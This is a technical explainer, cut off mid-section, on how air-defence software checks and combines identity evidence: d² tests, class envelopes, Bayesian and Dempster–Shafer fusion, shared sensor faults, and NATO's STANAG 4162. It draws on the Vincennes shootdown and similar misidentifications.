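Suppose a crew has labelled a track as a hostile missile diving at the ship. In the software's model of this invented missile type, the average vertical rate is −25 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of such missiles would be within 10 of the average. The track shows the object climbing at 8 metres per second, with a typical error of 3. The gap is 33 and its variance is 10² + 3² = 109, so d², the squared gap divided by the variance, is 33²/109, or about 10.

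If the label is right and the variations follow the usual bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution. For a single measurement, 99 percent of values fall below 6.63. A value of 10 is above that limit, so the software flags a hold. A correctly labelled missile would produce a gap this large about once in 600 tests. The test does not account for what else the object could be, so this result does not mean the label is 600 times more likely to be wrong than right.

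The limit rises with the number of measurements in d², from 6.63 for one to 9.21 for two and 11.34 for three. A designer who compared speed, height and vertical rate together but kept the limit at 6.63 would flag about 8 percent of correct labels instead of 1 percent.

Testing measurements together can also reveal conflicts that separate tests would miss. Diving aircraft tend to speed up, so suppose that dive steepness and speed have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. If an object's dive is two standard deviations steeper than predicted and its speed is two standard deviations higher, d² is only 4.4. If the dive is two standard deviations steeper but the speed is two standard deviations lower, d² is 40, far above the limit of 9.21. In both cases, each measurement would pass a separate test.

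### Limits for each type

A simpler check uses a class envelope, the range of movement that a system accepts as typical of one type. In *Joint Target Tracking and Classification with Particle Filtering and Mixture Kalman Filtering*, Angelova and Mihaylova (2006) gave commercial aircraft a speed range of 100 to 300 metres per second and military aircraft 150 to 650. They also allowed commercial aircraft to accelerate at up to 2g along each axis and military aircraft at up to 5g, where 1g is the acceleration due to gravity. Under these speed ranges, an object at 120 metres per second cannot be military, one at 400 cannot be commercial, and one between 150 and 300 could be either.

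A hard limit of 300 metres per second treats 299 and 301 as completely different, even if the radar cannot measure speed that precisely. Angelova and Mihaylova instead gave each speed a score for each class. At 200 metres per second their formulas give 0.55 for commercial aircraft and 0.185 for military, so that speed favours a commercial aircraft by about three to one. Above roughly 270 metres per second, the military score is higher. Radar measures speed over the ground, and an airliner with a strong tailwind can exceed 270 metres per second, so graded scores can still mislead if they ignore the wind.

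*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) reports a more recent simulation that used envelopes for eight types of aircraft and missile. Five of these envelopes show how much the types can overlap.

| Type | Speed (m/s) | Greatest height (feet) | Fastest climb (m/s) | Fastest turn (degrees/s, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
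| Airliner | 75 to 105 | 45,000 | 40 | 11 |
| Bomber | 75 to 105 | 50,000 | 25 | 11 |
| Small civilian aircraft | 75 to 105 | 36,000 | 35 | 11 |
| Multi-role fighter | 50 to 390 | 50,000 | 110 | 23 |
| Small unmanned aircraft | 20 to 50 | 10,000 | 10 | 6 |

The table's speed range for the airliner is unrealistic. Airliners normally cruise at more than twice 105 metres per second, and one flying that slowly at 40,000 feet would stall. The tapes from the Vincennes show Iran Air 655 flying at 119 to 198 metres per second, which is too fast for the table's airliner range but well within its fighter range. A check that used these limits could therefore wrongly classify a real airliner as hostile, which is the error it is meant to prevent.

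### Weighing one type against another

The d² test can show that a label fits badly, but not which label would fit better. Bayesian updating compares the candidates. It starts with a probability for each type, multiplies it by how likely that type was to produce the reading, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

P(type | reading) = P(reading | type) × P(type) / (the same product summed over all types)

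Suppose that before checking the vertical rate, the crew thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the track is the diving missile and a 10 percent chance that it is an airliner. The software models airliners in this phase of flight as climbing at 10 metres per second, with a spread of 5. The measured climb is 8 metres per second. Under the bell-curve formula, that rate is about 250 times as likely for an airliner as for the missile. Dividing the nine-to-one odds in favour of "hostile" by 250 leaves a probability of about 3.5 percent that the track is the missile.

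The conclusion depends on the starting probability. A crew that was 99.9 percent sure of an attack would still be about 80 percent sure after the same reading. This is one reason to run the d² test as well, because its result does not depend on how strongly the crew expects an attack.

Now suppose the designers want one "hostile missile" class to cover many kinds of missile, so they widen its spread from 10 to 30. The object and the radar stay the same.

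| | Hostile spread of 10 | Hostile spread of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| d² for the hostile label | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Above the limit of 6.63? | Yes, so the software flags a hold | No |
| How much better "airliner" predicts the reading | About 250 times | About 9 times |
| Probability of "hostile", starting from 90% | 3.5% | 50% |

With the wider spread, a climbing airliner passes the check for a diving missile. The Tornado shot down in 2003 met the Patriot system's broad missile criteria in much the same way. Widening a class envelope makes the system less likely to miss an unusual missile, but it weakens the check for every aircraft in the area.

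The Bayesian comparison still lowers the probability of "hostile", because a class that allows for almost any vertical rate cannot give any particular rate a high probability. A hard limit tests only whether the rate falls inside the envelope. If the envelope for missiles ran from −85 to +35 metres per second, a climb of 8 metres per second would count as a match.

Narrowing the envelope also makes the check flag more genuine missiles. If the spread among real missiles were 20 but the software were set for 10, the check would flag about 18 percent of them instead of 1 percent. Designers therefore need evidence about how the likely threats fly.

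### Tracking and classifying together

In the examples so far, the software builds a track and then classifies it. Joint tracking and classification does both at once. The software runs a separate tracking filter for each type of object, and each filter assumes the object moves the way that type does. Each new reading raises the probability of the type whose filter predicted it best.

The method works without a picture of the object. *All Weather Perception* (2016), a paper on self-driving vehicles, describes the same approach for road users. Pedestrians can step in any direction, while wheels limit how cars, buses and bicycles can move. The software can therefore classify a road user by finding which motion model best predicts its path.

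Knowing the type also improves tracking, since a filter designed for sharp turns will follow a fighter better. But assuming the wrong type can make tracking worse. A filter built for airliners, for example, may reject readings from a sharply turning fighter as belonging to something else. Angelova and Mihaylova therefore kept a full filter running for each class, however unlikely that class seemed. In some earlier methods, all of the software's trial solutions could end up in one class, and the software then couldn't switch to another when the object's behaviour changed.

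Li and Jing (2018), in *Multi-target Joint Detection, Tracking and Classification Based on Generalized Bayesian Risk*, compared methods that track and classify objects jointly with tracking first and classifying afterwards. They simulated two objects moving steadily and one accelerating, and ran each method 1,000 times. Tracking first gave the worst classification, which they attributed to its using only the current estimate of position and speed. Their own joint method did best, though it classified only slightly better than another joint method.

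Li and Jing's software chose whichever answer had the lowest total penalty for wrong classes, inaccurate tracks and missed objects. When they cut the penalty for a missed object from 100 to 10, the software sometimes reported that the accelerating object wasn't there, because missing it now carried a lower penalty than risking a poor track or a wrong class. Setting the penalties is therefore a safety decision as well as a technical one.

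### A confident wrong answer

*Multi-sensor joint target detection, tracking and classification via Bernoulli filter* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which a joint method became confident in the wrong class. Class 1 objects could only fly straight, class 2 objects could also make gentle turns, and class 3 objects could make sharp ones. The simulated object belonged to class 2. Twenty sensors measured its distance every second, typically to within 5 metres, and the results were averaged over 100 runs.

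The object appeared at 6 seconds and flew straight until 25 seconds. All three classes could do this, but the software quickly settled on class 1. It switched to class 2 only when the object began to turn at 26 seconds. The software's model had class 1 flying straight every second, but gave class 2 and class 3 objects already flying straight only an 80 percent chance of continuing. Each second of straight flight therefore counted as evidence for class 1, so better sensors would not have prevented the early mistake.

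Hachour and colleagues argue that the software should be able to leave a target's identity undecided when its movement fits more than one label. Their example includes cargo ships that never manoeuvre, military boats that can accelerate moderately and fast pirate boats that can accelerate sharply. While a vessel holds a steady course, it could be any of the three. A moderate manoeuvre rules out the cargo ship, and a sharp one leaves only the pirate boat. Their method uses belief functions, which can assign belief to a group such as "military or pirate" without dividing it between the members.

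In these examples, an unusual manoeuvre can rule out a type, but ordinary movement rarely confirms one, because an airliner and a bomber can both fly straight and level for hours. A kinematic check is therefore much better for finding a reason to hold fire than for proving that a target is hostile.

### What the 2026 simulation measured

Bhutia and colleagues applied a similar idea to air combat. They generated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of their eight types, using the envelopes in their table. They cut each flight into one-second pieces and trained three machine-learning classifiers on movement and radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. Individually, the classifiers were right about 81, 76 and 74 percent of the time. The software then combined their answers, including those from earlier pieces of the same flight.

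The classifiers often confused bombers with airliners, and civilian helicopters with military ones, so the researchers let the software name both types in a pair, as in "bomber or airliner". This raised accuracy to 88 percent, compared with 85 percent for a standard way of combining the results, and cut the number of misclassified bomber pieces from 475 to 251. But "bomber or airliner" counted as correct for either type, so the 88 percent doesn't measure how often the software told a bomber from an airliner.

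The software classified more than 95 percent of air-to-air missiles and small drones correctly from the first second. Airliners were among the types that took longer, usually between two and ten seconds. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the test data, overall accuracy fell to about 73 percent.

The uncertain answer, "bomber or airliner", reflects the evidence better, but the next stage of the software could still turn it into a "hostile" label. That stage labels each object "hostile", "suspicious" or "non-hostile", and counts flying towards the observing aircraft as attacking behaviour. It places "bomber or airliner" in the middle threat level, along with objects of completely unknown type. By the published definitions, an approaching object at that level can be either "hostile" or "suspicious". An airliner could therefore be labelled hostile because the software could not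 identify it and it was flying towards the observing aircraft. The 93 percent accuracy reported for this stage measures how well the software reproduced the researchers' own labels, and does not show that it can detect what a pilot intends.

The simulation also trained and tested the classifiers on flights generated from the same limits, so it could not reveal errors in those limits. Each engagement had only one target, and no target behaved deceptively.

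Results from real radar data are rarer. *A recursive kinematic random forest and alpha beta filter classifier* describes a system that classified objects only by their movement, using a radar that did not measure height or Doppler (speed towards or away from the radar). It classified 82.6 percent of simulated data correctly and 79.7 percent of real data. The small drop is encouraging, but the system still got about one real case in five wrong. An overall rate also doesn't show which mistakes were common. A system that usually confused two kinds of boat would be much safer than one with the same score that confused airliners with missiles.

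### Types that move alike

More computing power cannot help a system tell two types of aircraft apart by their movement if both are moving in the same way. Bombers and airliners fly at similar heights and speeds, and so do many light aircraft and drones. Simulations can make such pairs look easier to separate than they are by assuming that they move differently. For example, Wei, Zhang and Yi (2021), in *Multi-target Joint Tracking and Classification Using the Trajectory PHD Filter*, distinguished three planes from three drones by assuming that planes turn at 4 degrees per second and drones at 15. Across 1,000 runs, the classification improved with time but fluctuated when objects appeared or disappeared.

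Real light aircraft don't always fit that division. One flying at 50 metres per second and banking at 45 degrees turns at about 11 degrees per second, which is closer to the rate assumed for a drone. If the software had no better model of a light aircraft in a steep turn, the aircraft could look more like a drone the longer it turned.

### Too little data, counted too often

A check on a short track can miss a conflict that a longer track would reveal. Suppose the radar has followed the climbing object in the missile example for only a few seconds, so the typical error in its vertical rate is 15 metres per second instead of 3. Then d² falls from 10 to 3.4, and the software flags nothing, even with the narrow hostile envelope. The probability of "hostile" falls only to about 60 percent. A crew that sees no warning might take this as support for the label, when the check had too little data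 to find a problem.

Turns are harder still to measure. Angelova and Mihaylova's simulated radar took a reading every five seconds, with a typical error of 100 metres in distance. An acceleration calculated from three such readings along one line has a typical error of about 1g, half the limit Angelova and Mihaylova set for commercial aircraft. Bhutia and colleagues' classifiers had 50 sets of measurements per second. A radar that rotated once every four seconds would need more than three minutes to collect 50 sets.

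As readings accumulate, the software can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that a steady descent is twice as likely for a missile as for an airliner, and that the two were equally likely beforehand. One reading of a descent then raises the probability of a missile to 67 percent. If the software treats ten readings of the same descent as independent, it doubles the odds each time and reaches 99.9 percent. But an airliner that has begun a normal descent will keep descending, so the later readings add much less than the first. The readings can also share an error, because a radar fault could shift all the height readings in the same direction.

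The early mistake by Li and colleagues' software had a similar cause. If an object able to turn has an 80 percent chance of continuing straight each second, it will usually turn within a few seconds, but a real pilot may decide once to fly straight for ten minutes. Under the 80 percent assumption, each straight second can multiply the odds in favour of class 1 by up to 1.25, and 19 of them can multiply the odds by about 70.

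Repeated checks can also raise false alarms. If the software tests a correct label once a second, with an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag each time, the chance of at least one false flag in a minute is about 45 percent. Designers can require several flags before calling a hold, but they must then account for correlation between successive readings, because one brief error could produce several flags.

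### Objects outside the list

Bayesian updating divides all the probability among the types on its list, even if the object is none of them. Birds, weather and other clutter can also produce tracks, and according to *Classification of primary radar tracks using Gaussian mixture models* (2009), many non-aircraft tracks get past the filters in US aviation radars.

If the software has only the diving missile and airliner classes, with the original spreads of 10 and 5, it can treat a steep climb as strong evidence of a diving missile. For example, a friendly fighter takes off and climbs at 60 metres per second. Its d² is about 66 for the missile and 74 for the airliner, so it fits neither class. But the missile class has the wider spread, so its probability falls more slowly at extreme values. The software calculates that the reading is about 21 times as likely for a missile as for an airliner,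 which raises the probability of "hostile" from 90 to 99.5 percent.

The d² test catches this error because both values are far above 6.63. A system needs to check whether any type on its list fits well, not just which one fits best. Adding an "unknown" class can help, but the designers still have to choose how widely to spread its predictions. If the spread is too narrow, the class will miss strange objects. If it is too wide, the class will give every movement such a low probability that almost any other class can score higher.

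### A check on the wrong track

These calculations are reliable only if the measurements belong to the object the crew is asking about. If they belong to another aircraft, the check can make a false label look certain. Suppose the target is the climbing airliner, but the software takes its vertical rate from a second aircraft descending at 22 metres per second. That is close to the −25 metres per second expected of the missile, so d² is less than 0.1. The odds of "hostile" rise from 9:1 to about 17 million:1, even though the arithmetic is correct.

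This can happen when two aircraft fly close together. In the warship example, the predicted distance was 58.4 kilometres and the gate extended about 580 metres either side. Suppose the radar misses the contact on that scan but picks up another aircraft at 58.8 kilometres. The 400-metre gap gives a d² of 3.2, so the software accepts the reading and moves the track most of the way towards the second aircraft. The track may then follow that aircraft with the original label still attached, and later readings will fit because they all come from the wrong aircraft.

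Such mistakes can also corrupt other evidence about identity. In Zheng and Wang's example, parts of a target vibrate at a characteristic rate, which slightly alters the radar echo and can help to identify the target's type. If the software assigns another object's echoes to the track, it mixes two vibration patterns. Their method therefore treats some assigned readings as possibly wrong, estimates the vibration from the overall pattern, and uses that estimate to assign the readings again. The method relies on wrong assignments being fairly rare.

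A small d² after two tracks have crossed is therefore weak evidence that each label is still on the right aircraft. The software needs to record that the crossing was ambiguous and show this beside the label until other evidence resolves the ambiguity. When the aircraft are far apart, as in the probable mix-up over track 4474 on the Vincennes, comparing positions as well as movement is enough.

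## How are several sensors combined, and how does a disagreement show?

When a track has switched to the wrong aircraft, a second sensor may still be following the right one. A warship might have its own radar, an IFF interrogator, a receiver for other craft's transmissions, and tracks from nearby ships. Sensor fusion combines the data from these sources into one estimate, which helps only if the software matches reports about the same object and the sources do not all make the same mistake.

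### Matching the tracks

Suppose a frigate is also tracking the contact that is approaching the warship. The software first has to align the two ships' tracks in time and space. If the frigate's latest reading is three seconds older than the warship's, the software moves the frigate's track forward by about 600 metres, the distance the contact has travelled since. It also uses each ship's position and heading to place both tracks on a common map. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a study of connected cars, describes two further steps, in which the software groups the tracks that seem to belong to one object and then merges each group into a single track.

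The d² test can group the tracks. Suppose the aligned tracks are 300 metres apart along one line, and each has a typical error of 150 metres. The variance of the gap is 150² + 150² = 45,000, so d² is 300²/45,000, or 2. That is below the limit of 6.63, so the software accepts them as one object. If they were 900 metres apart, d² would be 18, and the software would reject the match.

If several pairs pass the test at once, the software can accept the best match first, as it does with single readings. In *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026), a study of road vehicles, an unmatched reading starts a tentative track, which the software confirms only after enough further readings.

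These calculations assume random errors, but a wrong heading shifts every reading the same way. A one-degree heading error makes the frigate misplace a contact 60 kilometres away by about 1,050 metres. With no other error, d² between the two ships' tracks of that contact is about 24, so the software treats one aircraft as two. If the aircraft is friendly, its IFF reply may be attached to only one of the tracks, and the other will look like an aircraft that does not reply. If a second aircraft is flying about a kilometre from the first, the software may merge the two instead.

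Matching is harder when a sensor measures only direction. Electronic support measures (ESM) receivers pick up a target's own radar and radio signals, but a single receiver usually gives a bearing and no distance. At a range of 60 kilometres, a bearing error of two degrees shifts the estimated position by about two kilometres. If an airliner and a fighter are flying 1.5 kilometres apart, the software could easily attach the fighter's radar signal to the airliner. This would add evidence that the airliner was military and remove evidence that the fighter was.

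*Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (Taghavi, Song and colleagues, 2016) suggests matching reports by other features when positions are missing. Large ships, for example, tend to have different transmitters and top speeds from small ones. But the reasoning becomes circular if the software attaches a military radar signal to a track because the track already looks military, then counts the signal as independent confirmation.

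### Combining identity reports

Once the software has matched the reports, it can apply the Bayesian updating described earlier once for each source. Suppose each of two sources labels as "hostile" 90 percent of enemy aircraft and 5 percent of all other aircraft. A hostile report is then 90/5, or 18, times as likely for an enemy aircraft as for any other. If one aircraft in 100 in the area is an enemy, the starting odds are 1 to 99. One hostile report raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of 15 percent. A second raises them to 324 to 99, or 77 percent.

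Multiplying by 18 twice assumes that the sources' errors are independent, meaning that when one source is wrong about a civilian aircraft, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong too. Both would then mislabel the same civilian aircraft 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent, of the time.

Taghavi and colleagues simulated a single ship to measure the gain from combining sources. The ship was 5 metres long and travelled at 28 metres per second, and the software had to assign it to one of three classes. A radar supplied its speed, and an ESM receiver supplied its length and the strength of its signals. Each of the 100 runs had 100 time steps.

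| Features used | Correct class reported |
|---|---|
| Speed | 82% |
| Signal strength | 87% |
| Length | 90% |
| Speed and length | 92% |
| Speed and signal strength | 98% |
| All three | 99% |

Length was the best single feature, but adding it to speed helped less than adding signal strength did. This is probably because the length measurements had a typical error of 5 metres, as large as the difference in length between one class and the next. Using length alone, the software usually favoured the right class but never gave it a very high probability, so length could do little to correct a mistake based on speed.

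The simulation shows that different kinds of evidence can support each other, but its percentages are a poor guide to real performance. The ship always belonged to the third class, so software that always output "class 3" would have scored 100 percent. The test therefore could not measure how often the software would mistake a larger, slower ship for a small, fast one. The simulation also gave each class a fixed range of signal strengths, but a real signal weakens with distance. The researchers also made the errors in the three features independent and left correlation between features to future work.

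### When sources share a fault

Suppose now that 2 of the 5 percentage points in each source's error rate come from one fault that affects both. When the fault is present, both sources mislabel the aircraft. The other 98 percent of the time, each has its own separate chance of error. That chance must be about 3.06 percent to bring the total to 5. The probability that both are wrong is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021

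or about 2.1 percent. Each source is exactly as accurate as before, but they now agree on a false hostile more than eight times as often.

| | Independent errors | 2 points from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources wrongly report "hostile" | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| False agreements per 10,000 harmless aircraft | 25 | About 209 |
| Probability of an enemy after two hostile reports, starting from 1% | 77% | 28% |

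The last row assumes that the two sources still detect enemies independently. Software that did not account for the shared fault would show 77 percent when the correct figure was 28. Adding a third source with the same fault would hardly help. Three independent sources would all misidentify one harmless aircraft in 8,000, but three with the shared fault would still all misidentify about one in 50.

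Different types of sensor can share a fault when they depend on the same equipment. Two radars may take their heading from one compass, so a compass error turns both pictures by the same angle and the radars agree on the wrong position. The misalignment that Iran reported in the Flight 752 case would have had this effect on any other sensor using the launcher's heading. If several sensors use one clock and it is two seconds slow, they will all misplace a contact moving at 200 metres per second by 400 metres. A slow data link delays every track it carries, and a failed one can remove several sources at once. The fault can also be in the target, as when two ships challenge a friendly jet and neither gets a reply because the jet's transponder is broken.

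*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes similar problems in driverless cars. Fusion software often treats sensor failures as independent. This is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera and leaves the radar working, but less so when a calibration error shifts positions or a software fault freezes or delays the data before fusion. After a calibration error, each sensor can still appear to work normally. The paper therefore recommends separate fault detection alongside backup sensors.

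To find a shared fault, designers have to count how often the sources are wrong about the same aircraft. Testing each source alone will not reveal the fault, because each has a 5 percent error rate in both columns of the table. In a trial with 1,000 harmless aircraft, designers should expect two or three joint errors if the sources are independent and about 21 if they share this fault.

### Counting one report twice

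Two reports are most dependent when one repeats the other. Suppose a warship classifies a contact as hostile and sends the label to a frigate. The frigate has no evidence of its own, but it copies the label onto its track and sends that track back. If the warship's software counts this as a second source, its estimated probability that the contact is hostile rises from 15 to 77 percent, although nobody has observed anything new. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) note in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* that engineers call such double-counted information a "rumour".

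Separate observers can also repeat the same evidence. Daniel (2010), in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, imagines two military experts watching an aircraft from the same hotel terrace. Their opinions are heavily dependent because they share a viewpoint, a method and probably similar training. If one of them watched a radar screen several kilometres away, their agreement would be much stronger evidence. Daniel also warns against judging independence by whether the answers match, because independent sources should often agree when they are right.

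Double counting also makes a position look too precise. If two independent tracks each have a typical error of 100 metres, their average has a typical error of about 71 metres. If one track is a copy of the other, the error is still 100 metres. Covariance intersection avoids this false precision by assuming nothing about how closely the tracks' errors are related. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* recommends it when that relationship is unknown. In this example, covariance intersection would leave the estimated error at 100 metres, which is right for a copy but too cautious for two independent tracks.

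Software that combines identity reports needs a record of where each one came from. Bodenmüller (2018), in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, points out that military data links such as Link 16 carry only the final identity. The crew of a ship that receives "hostile" cannot tell what evidence the sender had, or whether some of it came from their own ship.

### NATO's method

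NATO's standard for combining identification data, STANAG 4162, has units exchange the evidence behind a label instead of the label alone. Bodenmüller, an engineer at Airbus, describes the steps:

1. The software matches a sensor's report to a track.
2. It looks up how likely the sensor is to give that report for each kind of object it can distinguish. These probabilities form a "likelihood vector", which the unit can send to others.
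3. It translates the vector into a common set of classes, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each either civil or military.
4. It compares every pair of sources for conflicts and shows the results to the operator.
5. It multiplies the vectors together and applies Bayes' rule, starting from the expected mix of forces in the area.
6. It recommends an identity, such as "friend", "suspect" or "hostile".

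In the fourth step, the software looks for three kinds of conflict. One source may make a class very likely while another makes it very unlikely, two sources may strongly favour different classes, or two whole vectors may be too far apart. After the fifth step, the software compares the combined evidence with the expected mix of forces, so it can alert the operator when the evidence strongly favours a class that should be rare. None of these comparisons would expose a fault that made all the sources agree.

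The recommendation depends on a table of losses as well as on the probabilities. Suppose the probability of an enemy is 77 percent, and the table gives a loss of 100 for calling a harmless aircraft "hostile" and 20 for calling an enemy "suspect". The expected loss is 0.23 × 100 = 23 for "hostile" and 0.77 × 20 = 15.4 for "suspect", so the software recommends "suspect". A higher alert state can use a different table. If the loss for calling an enemy "suspect" rises to 40, the expected loss for "suspect" becomes 30.8 and the recommendation changes to "hostile". A crew that sees only the label would not know that the evidence about the aircraft has stayed the same.

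Stroscher and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, tested a prototype of the process with simulated and live data in a German air-defence control centre. They found that the software reliably detected when sources gave inconsistent evidence and could alert the operator "if desired". But they give no error rates, and they warn that live data behaved differently from what specifications had suggested.

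They also write that multiplying the vectors depends on the sources being conditionally independent. The standard does address sources that break this assumption, since the contents list of the 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, which NATO has since replaced, includes a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies". But the list does not describe those options, so the public record does not show how well NATO systems handle a shared fault.

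### Evidence theory and its measure of conflict

Bayesian fusion needs a probability for each class, even when a sensor cannot separate two of them. Hachour and colleagues avoided this for ships by using belief functions from Dempster–Shafer theory, which grew out of Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s. Each source distributes a total "mass" of 1 among the possible answers and groups of answers, so it can assign mass to two classes together without dividing it between them. Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* describes a US Navy-funded testbed that combines aircraft-type reports by both Bayesian and evidential methods.

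Suppose a radar assigns a mass of 0.7 to "airliner" and 0.3 to "either", while an ESM receiver assigns 0.8 to "fighter" and 0.2 to "either". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one sensor by each mass from the other, and assigns each product to whatever the two hypotheses have in common.

| | Receiver: fighter (0.8) | Receiver: either (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: airliner (0.7) | Nothing in common: 0.56 | Airliner: 0.14 |
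| Radar: either (0.3) | Fighter: 0.24 | Either: 0.06 |

The mass that falls on contradictory pairs is the conflict, K, which is 0.56 here. The rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − K so that the total is 1 again:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) for all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Dividing by 0.44 gives about 0.55 for "fighter", 0.32 for "airliner" and 0.14 for "either". In the theory, 0.55 is the belief in "fighter". The plausibility of "fighter", which includes all the mass that does not rule it out, is about 0.68. The final figures do not show that more than half of the original mass was in conflict.

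### Zadeh's example

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which the rule fails badly. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives 99 percent to meningitis and 1 percent to a brain tumour, and the other gives 99 percent to concussion and 1 percent to a tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) calculates K as 0.9999. The doctors agree only on a tumour, which has a mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing this by 1 − K gives 1, so the rule treats a tumour as certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

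The same could happen with a target. If a radar gave 99 percent to "airliner" and 1 percent to "missile", while a receiver gave 99 percent to "fighter" and 1 percent to "missile", the combined result would give 100 percent to "missile".

One reply is that the result is correct if the inputs are. Daniel points out that the first doctor gave concussion no support, which under this theory means it is impossible. The second doctor ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both doctors are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. On this view, the mistake was to treat them as completely reliable.

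A small change to the numbers supports Daniel's argument. If each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives about 49 percent each to meningitis and concussion, and 1.5 percent to a tumour. The absurd certainty came from the zeros, which real sensors should almost never report.

*Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, builds on a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni, who blamed the way Zadeh had modelled the problem. The guide assumes that at least one doctor is right, rather than both. About 98 percent of the belief mass then goes to "meningitis or concussion". For a target, the equivalent result would be "airliner or fighter", which is a good reason to hold fire.

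Critics do not accept that the rule itself is sound. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han built a version of the problem from two electrical circuits that drove three lights, and simulated the result. The first circuit sent 90 percent of its current to one light, the second sent 90 percent to another, and both sent 10 percent to the third. With both circuits on, the lights received about 45, 45 and 10 percent of the current, not the zero, zero and 100 percent that the rule gives. But currents through a light add, so the set-up was bound to produce an average, and the result does not show that evidence should combine in the same way.

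Their other example is more troubling. Suppose a radar divides its mass between "fighter" and "fighter or bomber", while a receiver gives 0.9 to "airliner" and cannot distinguish fighters from bombers. The conflict, K, is 0.9, yet the combined result is the same as the radar's alone. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, defend this result because the radar had ruled out an airliner and the rule assumes that every source is fully reliable. They accept this assumption as a limitation and recommend weighting each source by its reliability.

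Xu and colleagues also show that Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule when all the probabilities are precise, so switching to Bayesian fusion does not avoid Zadeh's problem. With equal starting probabilities, Bayes' rule would also make the tumour certain. Any method that multiplies likelihoods, including NATO's, can produce false certainty if its tables contain zeros that the sensors do not justify.

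### Why the conflict should stay visible

Averaging the sensors' probabilities avoids false certainty, but it hides disagreement between them. Suppose two sensors each give 50 percent to "airliner" and 50 percent to "fighter". In another case, one sensor gives 99 percent to "airliner" and the other gives 99 percent to "fighter". The average is 50–50 in both cases, and Bayes' rule also gives 50–50 if the two types were equally likely beforehand. In the first case, the crew needs better data. In the second, a sensor may be faulty, or the software may have combined reports about two different aircraft as if they were one, so more data from the same sensors might not help.

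Averaging movements can be just as misleading. If one source shows a contact climbing at 8 metres per second and another shows it descending at 22, the average is a descent of 7 metres per second, which neither source measured. If the readings came from two different aircraft, the average is wrong for both.

Displaying K alone would not solve this. K is 0.98 for the two confident, opposed sensors, but it is still 0.5 for the two uncertain sensors, even though their reports are identical. If the uncertain sensors had both put all their mass on "airliner or fighter", K would have been zero. Daniel therefore argues that users need to know why a conflict arose as well as how large it is. A crew would need to see which sources disagree, what each one reported and how the software matched them to the track.

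Some rules for combining evidence preserve the conflict in their results. Daniel calculates that Ronald Yager's rule assigns 99.99 percent of the mass in Zadeh's example to "any of the three". This doesn't help much with a diagnosis, but it would stop a weapon from treating contradictory evidence as an identification.

### Finding the faulty sensor

A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes comparing each sensor with a prediction from its recent history. If a radar and a data link have both shown a contact climbing and the link suddenly shows a steep descent, the link is more likely to be wrong. This method works less well for a fault present from the start, because there is no sudden change to detect.

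The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) applies the d² test to each sensor over time. If a sensor's readings keep falling too far from the predictions, the software increases the error it assumes for that sensor. If two sensors are equally precise, tripling the assumed error of one cuts its share of the estimate from 50 to 10 percent. In the textbook's example, rain disturbs a camera while a radar works normally. The software relies more on the radar until the rain clears, then restores the camera's share.

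But the prediction itself may be wrong. If a target turns sharply, the first sensor to detect the turn will disagree with the prediction, and the software could give less weight to the only sensor that is right. For identification, flagging a sensor's unusual readings is therefore safer than giving them less weight without telling the crew.

Hallyburton and Pajic's system estimates how far to trust each source and track. It uses laser scans to work out what a source should be able to detect, so that it does not penalise a sensor for missing an object behind a building, and compares this with what the source reports. It then gives distrusted sources less weight and flags or removes distrusted tracks. In simulated city traffic with deliberately corrupted data, it identified compromised sources with nearly 90 percent accuracy and removed 94 percent of the tracking error that the attacks added.

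These results come from road traffic and do not show how the system would perform with aircraft. The system also rates a source partly by whether it agrees with sources already rated reliable. If two radars share a compass error, they could make a third, correct radar look unreliable. To find such an error, the crew needs a reference that does not depend on the compass, such as a landmark at a known bearing.

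## How can a broadcast identity be checked against measured movement?

Passing airliners can reveal a compass error like this because most of them calculate their position from satellite signals and broadcast it by radio, as ships do. The broadcasts also include an identity, so a crew can learn what a contact is supposed to be without sending it an IFF challenge. But most of these messages contain no proof of the sender or the position, so software has to test them against the laws of motion and other measurements.

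### What aircraft and ships broadcast

Aircraft broadcast through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), and ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The US federal regulation *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* (eCFR) sets out what an aircraft must transmit. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026), a study of false ship positions, lists the main contents of an AIS position report.

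| | ADS-B | AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 24-bit aircraft address, flight name, air traffic control code | Nine-digit Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI) |
| Position | Latitude, longitude, and height by air pressure and by satellite | Latitude and longitude |
| Movement | Velocity | Speed, course, heading and rate of turn |
| Type | Category of aircraft, length and width | Sent in separate messages |
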